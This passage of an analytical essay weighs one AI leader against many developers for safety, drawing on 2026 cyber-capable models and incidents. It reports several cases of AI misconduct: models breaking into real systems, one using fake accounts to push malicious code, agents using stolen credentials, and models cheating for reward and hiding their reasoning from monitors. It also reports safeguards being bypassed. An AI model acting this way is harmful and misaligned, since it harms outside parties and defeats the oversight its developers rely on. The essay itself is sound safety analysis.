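|---|---|---|
| Nearest less careful rival | Domestic, 6 weeks behind | Foreign, 35 weeks behind |
| Reserve | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Allowance for error | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Usable time | 2 weeks | 26 weeks |

The domestic rival determines how much time a company has for safety work, unless the two companies coordinate. Coordinating gives them 13 times as long. They don't necessarily need a contract, but each has to believe the other will stop at the same point.

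A leader with more rivals needs a larger allowance. Each rival has about a 5% chance of arriving before the low end of its 90% interval. With four such rivals and independent errors, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

The leader may also be more likely to overestimate its time than to underestimate it. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a benchmark threshold has often been a little lucky. If testers run more closed models than open ones, this luck favors the closed models, which then seem to arrive earlier than they should.

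The leader's time also starts to run out as soon as its model has the dangerous ability, which may be well before anyone outside the company knows. In the example, six weeks of private testing would take three times as long as a leader acting alone has.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws, shows how such a lead can run down in practice.

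| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff have a version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Selected defenders get access through Project Glasswing | 6 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 8 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 more widely, with safeguards | 15 |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 | 20 |
| 14 August | Zhipu announces GLM-5.3 | 24 |
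| 23 October | Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34 |

Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, April, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps it has seen. By late June, GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Mythos Preview therefore probably put Anthropic no more than about eight weeks ahead of its closest American rival.

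Defenders had longer than eight weeks because OpenAI was cautious about hacking too. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave defenders early access through its own programme, and that in September it planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. The closest rivals that were less careful about hacking were the Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

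In July, scaling01 forecast when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on the ECI. The trend for Chinese models as a group gave 7 March 2027, with a 90% interval from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. The trends for individual companies gave earlier dates, 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December 2026 for Zhipu.

Evidence from later releases is mixed. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. But that index mostly measures everyday usefulness, and the forecast was about general ability. Moonshot's own results, summarised in Korean in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), show K3.1 Pro scoring 65.7% on command-line tasks, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On ProgramBench, where models must rebuild whole programs, it scored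 31.5% against 65.0% for a leading closed model. The forecast of a match around the turn of the year still looks reasonable.

Chinese developers got close much sooner at building attacks. In July, Kimi K3 had failed to produce a single exploit of the most serious kind, but on 29 September Anthropic announced that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) based this on Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks without human help. Zhipu published the model's weights in late August, less than five months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview.

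GLM-5.3 probably isn't as good as Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that its hacking score matches those of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 came out. But an attacker only needs a model good enough to break into the target.

Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues still got past those safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

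Moonshot gave up more with K3.1 Pro by removing hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. Adding a skill that a model never learned takes more work than training away a refusal. But the model's score on Moonshot's own exploit benchmark fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, which is still high.

### What defenders finished in time

With early access, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes one flaw that had been in the browser for 20 years. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, warned that other teams might have to put everything else aside to do the same (quoted in Willison, 2026).

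By 22 May, about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. As the title of *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* suggests, fixing them is slower than finding them, because developers have to write and test each fix and users have to install it.

A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox before Mozilla's published fixes reached users. They imitated an unskilled attacker with only the information available when each version came out, and tested all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case the model built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything more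 than loading the page.

GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest attack took 12 hours. No safeguard stopped the model. In the most recent versions of Firefox, the published flaw alone wasn't enough to get past the browser's protections, so the model combined it with an unpublished one. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

The experiment was harder than the price of $1,000 per attack suggests. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome browser without breaking into it.

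The time for which users are exposed is roughly

exposure = wait for the update − time to build an attack

If users wait a week for an update and an attack takes two days to build, they are exposed for five days. If the attack takes an expert three weeks to build, the update arrives first. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but many organisations take longer to install them because they have to arrange downtime and check that an update won't crash their systems, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains.

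Keeping source code secret gives only limited protection. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows updates without seeing the source code. Ament and colleagues haven't tested whether open models can do this, but they expect the threat to grow as those models improve. They advise developers to keep each fix private until it is ready to ship, and then to ship it faster.

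Faster attacks also weaken the case for the custom of giving a developer up to 90 days to fix a reported flaw before anyone publishes it. The custom is based on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime, which a security expert in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* says no longer holds. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models defenders' "preparation time" and estimates it at four to seven months. A single 90-day wait would use up roughly 40% to 75% of that time.

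### A secret that two companies kept

Even a short lead may give a leader useful time if the rival that catches up keeps the same secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. As far as outsiders can tell, neither had this knowledge to itself for long. Both told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public.

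Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on two other algorithms. Those attacks didn't affect any system in use, so publishing them did little harm.

The remedy for the December weaknesses is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. American and British authorities have set a general goal of finishing by the start of 2031, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic and OpenAI Move AI Safeguard Migration* (2026), though the US government is now urging everyone to go faster. Eight large technology companies supported that call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

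If the discoveries date from October 2026, a less careful developer four to eight months behind could find the same weaknesses between February and June 2027. The two companies might finish their move just in time. An organisation that waited until 2031 would be exposed for at least about three and a half years. The real dates could be earlier or later, because the discoveries came from unreleased models and cryptographic ability may not follow the general trend.

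The announcement may help rivals a little, since they now know there is something to find. But it doesn't name an algorithm, and the companies could hardly have persuaded the rest of the internet to hurry without giving a reason.

### Tasks that fit and tasks that don't

The table compares the time that real safety tasks took, or will take, with the two results from the worked example.

| Task | Time | Fits in 2 weeks? | Fits in 26 weeks? |
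|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary outside test of Kimi K3's hacking skills | 1 week | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu's extra safety work before releasing GLM-5.3's weights | 2 weeks | Barely | Yes |
| Mozilla's 423 fixes | About 4 weeks | No | Yes |
| Private use of Mythos Preview before its restricted release | 6 weeks | No | Yes |
| From that release to Fable 5, with safeguards for wider use | 9 weeks | No | Yes |
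| Customary limit for fixing a reported flaw | 13 weeks | No | Yes |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's change of cryptography | Up to 30 weeks | No | Perhaps |
| The general goal for changing cryptography | About 4 years | No | No |
| A reliable way to control much more capable models | Unknown | Very unlikely | Unknown |

These are calendar times, and the people involved could have done some of the work faster or more thoroughly. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 seven days after its release, but the assessment covered only hacking and used a small set of tests. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for releasing Fable 5 when it did.

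If testing finds a fault, the developer also needs time to repair the model and test it again. Suppose a full evaluation takes two weeks and a repair takes four. A two-week lead is long enough to find a fault but not to fix it, while a 26-week lead allows an initial evaluation and four rounds of repair and retesting. That may be enough for ordinary faults in safeguards, where developers know what a successful repair looks like.

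Basic alignment research is harder to schedule because nobody knows which idea will work. Imagine a problem that researchers have a 2% chance of solving in any given month. The chance that they solve it within n months is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance of finishing the research in time is about 1% with a lead of two weeks, 11% with six months and 70% with five years. If AI made the research three times as fast, six months would equal 18 months of research at the original pace, and the chance would rise to about 30%. This is a good reason to save a lead until AI can do much of the safety work, but even then the leader would probably run out of time. Most of the research on problems of this kind needs to be done before the leader has to stop.

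A short pause can also reveal that a longer one is necessary. If two weeks of tests show that a model is deceiving its developers, the leader won't have time to fix the problem before its domestic rival catches up. But it could show the evidence to that rival and to the government, and ask them to stop as well. Securing the other 24 weeks this way may be the most valuable use of the first two.

### Whether companies spend their leads on safety

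In late 2026, the leading companies were arguing about how to use their leads. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

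The technical problem behind the debate can't be solved in a few months. Mills reports that researchers have found no way to control the most advanced models. As models get better at earning rewards in training, they also get better at cheating to earn them. Some internal models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, which weakens one of the main methods of monitoring them. Insiders disagree about whether these problems can be fixed.

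Keeping a model internal makes it harder for outsiders to misuse or distil it, but offers much less protection against a model that its own developer can't control. For example, an unreleased model was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic made a similar point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping a model internal also doesn't necessarily slow the company's own research.

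There is some evidence that AI companies have sacrificed speed for safety. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised a proposal by its chief scientist to limit AI development across the industry. Neither company told Mills the length of its delays, and several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

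The Mythos Preview case fits this mixed picture. Anthropic used its lead to restrict who could use a dangerous model, which lost it some sales and gave defenders several months, but it kept training more capable models throughout. In November its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), 13 points above the estimate for Mythos Preview. At the 16 points a year that scaling01 measured for Zhipu, a follower would need almost ten months to cover those 13 points.

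## Whether many developers learn more about safety than one leader

A leader that uses its lead for safety work still depends on its own staff to think of everything that could go wrong. Other developers may find faults that the leader misses, but the closer they are to catching up, the less time the leader has to look for faults itself.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished goods for which only the best contribution counts from goods for which only the worst counts. If several teams look for a cure for a disease, everyone can use the best one they find. If several families each maintain a stretch of the wall that protects their island from the sea, the island floods when the water rises above the lowest stretch. Safety knowledge is like the cure, so adding developers makes it more likely that someone discovers how to make AI safe. But careful behaviour is like the wall, and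 adding developers also makes it more likely that one of them neglects safety.

### What extra developers add

Suppose any method of training a very capable AI has a 30% chance of a deep flaw that its developer won't notice in time. If a single leader builds the only such system, there is a 30% chance that the world depends on a flawed one. If five developers use five unrelated methods, the chance that all five systems are flawed falls to about 0.2% (0.3⁵), but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

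Which of those figures matters depends on whether sound systems can contain a flawed one. If they can, five developers are much safer than one, because a single mistaken method no longer decides the outcome. But if one flawed system can cause a catastrophe by itself, having five developers is much more dangerous than having one.

Rivals also check one another. A company has a commercial reason to look for faults in a competitor's model, though it also has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. Customers and staff who distrust one developer can go to another.

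### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition affects the care that each team takes. The model has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

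The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, 0.9 for the leader and 0.7 for the follower, with enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win by choosing a level just below 0.8. Winning would then be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win, so it would race. The leader has to cut its own precautions until racing no longer pays for the follower, which happens when

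leader's safety = lead / enmity = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

To win from there, the follower would have to cut its safety level to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower stops. The chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader's advantage were 0.4 instead of 0.2, its safety level would be 0.8 and the chance of disaster 20%. The model therefore supports the single-leader argument, since a larger lead lets the leader be more careful without being overtaken.

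Extra teams tend to shrink the lead. The average gap between the best two teams is µ / (n + 1), so with µ at 1 it falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| Maximum capability (µ) | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | Only their own | 56% | 72% |
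| 1 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% |
| 6 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | Only their own | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 6 | Everyone's | 8% | 19% |

When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so every kind of race is safer. Extra teams usually add danger, but the fifth row is an exception. Teams that know only their own capability take risks only if they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

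AI developers are probably closest to the case where everyone's capability is known, because they can test a rival's model on the day it comes out. In that case, extra teams always make a disaster more likely. But developers can't test a rival's unreleased models, and the theoretical model suggests that this secrecy could sometimes reduce the danger.

### What the race leaves out

Teams in this model don't learn anything and only choose how much speed to give up for safety, so the model can't show whether five developers would discover more than two. But it gives an idea of how much they would have to discover. In the table's third row, shared knowledge would have to remove about 38% of the remaining risk to make five teams as safe as two.

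Even that assumes that teams don't take less care when the technology gets safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers took less care when cars became safer, though economists still dispute how large the effect was. A developer with a better way of catching misbehaviour might similarly use it to release models sooner.

The race also has one round and one winner, while gradual progress gives developers many chances to react to each other. In 2020, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts modelled a longer race in which developers can suffer setbacks or punishment for unsafe behaviour. If one of them can achieve supremacy soon, those who ignore precautions win. In a longer race, the result depends on the size of the risk and the chance of getting caught, and under some conditions society would benefit from more risk-taking. More competition therefore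 has different effects at different stages of a takeoff.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that developers are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other and when one developer's accident would hurt all of them. American nuclear power companies, for example, founded an institute after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults, because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all.

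### Who pays for shared safety knowledge

A safety discovery that everyone can use is hard to fund, because each developer would rather someone else paid for it. Suppose a new test for deception costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million in accident costs. Together they would save $20 million, but a developer that paid for the test alone would lose $6 million.

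A single leader that had the whole market would receive the full $20 million, so it would pay for the test. This is an advantage of having one developer, but with one developer or many, the decision leaves out the benefit to everyone else. If the test also saved the public $100 million, it would be worth paying up to $120 million for, but the single leader would still pay no more than $20 million.

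Some safety work is profitable. Companies spent heavily on teaching models to follow human preferences because it made the models much more useful as well as less harmful. But research on detecting whether a model is secretly working against its developer attracts few customers until something goes wrong. Governments and charities can pay for this research, though the people they fund often lack access to the best models.

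### Failures that developers share

Five developers find many more faults than one only if they don't all overlook the same things. Statisticians have a rough rule for how many independent observations a group of similar ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The rule strictly holds only for averages, but it shows how quickly similarity reduces the value of having more developers. If ρ is 0.5, five developers are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and fifty are worth fewer than two.

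Many things make developers alike. They train on much of the same text, use similar designs and reinforcement learning, aim at the same benchmarks and hire one another's staff. Distillation also makes their models more alike, since a student model may copy its teacher's quirks along with its skills. Some developers use the same outside testing firms, so a mistake in one firm's tests can affect several of them.

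Similarity has an advantage, though, because developers whose models fail in the same way can learn from each other's reports instead of each having to find every fault itself. Extra developers probably help most when their methods are different enough for them to notice different things but similar enough for them to use each other's fixes.

### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most reliably, while its other three models were more willing to help with misuse, for example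 by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI also reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. A company that tests only its own models may not notice that it has chosen one side of such a trade-off. It may also have unintentionally trained its models to do well on its own tests, and is less likely to have done so for a rival's tests.

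OpenAI had already replaced the models with GPT-5 by the time the two companies published their results in August. Anthropic's researchers called the science of alignment evaluation "new and far from mature". The results don't show how much either company changed its training afterwards.

### How safety methods spread

Developers also learn from each other's publications. These dates show when some well-known methods first appeared and when other developers published their own versions or said they had used them.

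| Method | First published | Later use by others |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 | Anthropic, April 2022; Meta, July 2023 |
| Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles | Anthropic, December 2022 | DeepSeek, December 2024 |
| Company policies that tie safeguards to dangerous abilities | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta, February 2025 |
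| Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret | Anthropic, October 2023 | Google DeepMind, April 2024; OpenAI, June 2024 |

This is good evidence that safety knowledge spreads between companies, and in DeepSeek's case between the US and China. It seems to spread more slowly than knowledge about capability. OpenAI's policy followed Anthropic's within three months, but the other gaps are longer than six months. By contrast, DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after o1, although OpenAI had kept the method secret. Four chosen examples can't establish a rule, and a developer may have used a method long before publishing anything about it.

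Outsiders contributed to the list too. Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with important ideas behind its policy, and independent researchers published similar work on sparse autoencoders a month before Anthropic did.

### The escapes of summer 2026

The clearest case of several developers finding the same fault began in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to get in.

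On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

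Meta reported a similar case on 5 August, the third in recent weeks according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) reports that the model attacked another organisation's service during an evaluation by the security firm Irregular. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reports that Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner and said the attack resembled cases other companies had already reported.

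The order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the other companies to look for faults, or at least made it easier for them to speak publicly. A company that reports a fault after a rival has done so risks less embarrassment than the first company to report one. But neither Anthropic's search nor Meta's statement proves that OpenAI's report prompted it.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records requested by METR, an outside reviewer. The request therefore led the company to an incident that its own staff and its rivals' warnings had not revealed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

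The UK's AISI, a government tester, found a different problem when it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

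The two organisations later disagreed about what they had learned. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The improvement could be due either to better training or to the newer models recognising when they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, the fault remains and is harder to find. A company that reviewed its own models in private might never have had to answer that objection.

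Some faults also persisted after a developer had found them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security and on two habits of the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both habits in documents it published with earlier models, where other developers could have read about them, but the models still attacked real systems.

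### Safeguards that followers did not copy

Some followers have adopted much more of the leaders' methods for making models capable than of their safeguards. CAISI gave Zhipu's GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and the model refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 two weeks later, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a network.

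GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, and none of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it. Zhipu had evidently learned how to make a model refuse requests that sound criminal, but the model failed to refuse when testers presented the same kind of work as an ordinary technical task.

Part of the explanation may be that American companies use separate filters that monitor conversations and can block them. A follower that trains on Claude's answers can copy what Claude knows, but not the filter. A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't make users run a filter. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

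Zhipu also published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so other developers could learn about these only from government testers. Both companies took more care with their next models. Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to do safety work, and Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training. The public test results may have encouraged these changes, though neither company's safeguards were very strong afterwards.

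### What companies keep back

Leading American developers publish more about safety, but they decide what to leave out. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's best guess that the new estimate was right. But METR based that guess mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

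Jurkovic and colleagues had read a fuller version of the report than the public could. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Another developer that used the public report to decide how to monitor its own models would therefore have got too favourable an impression of that monitoring. To its credit, Anthropic did not use its power to veto or cut the review, but METR still couldn't publish the examples.

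METR, which had much deeper access, disagreed with Anthropic on another point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was low in July, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Rivals cannot detect some safety lapses, no matter how many rivals there are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Competitors could not have discovered this by testing Claude, and it became public because Anthropic disclosed it in its risk report.

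A dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile contact with outside reviewers can be. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

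The researchers give a different account. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. ABC News reports that they fear the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

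OpenAI hasn't said exactly which rules they broke, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, and sharing with an evaluator doesn't excuse every disclosure. But staff who see colleagues lose their jobs may share less with outsiders even when the rules allow it, which would slow learning between developers whichever account is true.

### Numbers or openness

The number of developers matters less if they don't share their findings. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of finding a particular fault, independently of the others.

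| Arrangement | Chance that a given developer learns of the fault |
|---|---|
| Five developers, none of which reports its findings | 20% |
| Five developers, each of which reports half its findings | 48% |
| Five developers, each of which reports everything | 67% |
| One developer, with no outside testers | 20% |
| One developer, with four outside teams as good as its own | 67% |

In this example, five secretive developers know no more about safety than one. A single developer with enough good outside testers knows as much as five that share everything.

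Outside teams are much smaller than the developers' own. According to Bot Mutiny, METR assessed Anthropic's research speed with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Anthropic has thousands of staff. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises a METR team access similar to an employee's, names other evaluators, and cites a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Dario Amodei had compared the idea to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

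*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects that comparison because a bank can't dismiss its regulator, while Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes. METR also has few staff, and says that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some. An accountant with such ties would usually have to refuse the audit. These are serious objections to relying on METR alone, but METR has still published conclusions that Anthropic presumably didn't want. In May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported an argument in its February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version.

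Outside reviewers can also carry lessons between companies that don't talk to each other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape the companies' control. A reviewer that sees four developers can tell whether a fault is common or limited to one of them, and can hold all four to the same standard, which no company can do for its rivals.

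### One leader under open review

A single leader that opened its work to many independent reviewers could probably learn most of what several secretive companies learn separately. It might also be able to show reviewers more, because a leader with no close rival would have less to fear from publishing sensitive information. Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence on research speed because it could help other developers.

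A single leader would also have less reason to invite outside reviewers. Customers couldn't leave for a safer competitor, and no rival's disclosure would prompt the leader to search its own records. The law would have to require the review and prevent the leader from choosing or dismissing the reviewers. Even then, they would be studying models that one company had built in one way. The leader could train models by several different methods for comparison, but the same managers would choose the methods, and the extra training runs would use chips and time.

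GPT-4 is the closest example of a single leader. OpenAI finished it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and no rival clearly matched it for about another year. OpenAI said it spent six months making the model safer, a long delay by later standards, and more than 50 outside experts helped to test it. But GPT-4 was far less dangerous than the models of 2026, several rivals were already training competitors, and one model's year-long lead is weak evidence of how a company would behave if it expected to stay ahead.

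Researchers therefore can't compare the two arrangements directly with existing evidence. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might still have searched its test records in July 2026, or the four incidents might have stayed unnoticed. A leader two years ahead might have tested Mythos 5 for longer before letting anyone use it, or might never have let AISI test it. Researchers could answer smaller questions, such as how many faults outsiders find that developers missed, and how many months pass between one developer's report and another developer's fix. They would need the dates when developers found and fixed each fault, which most developers don't publish.
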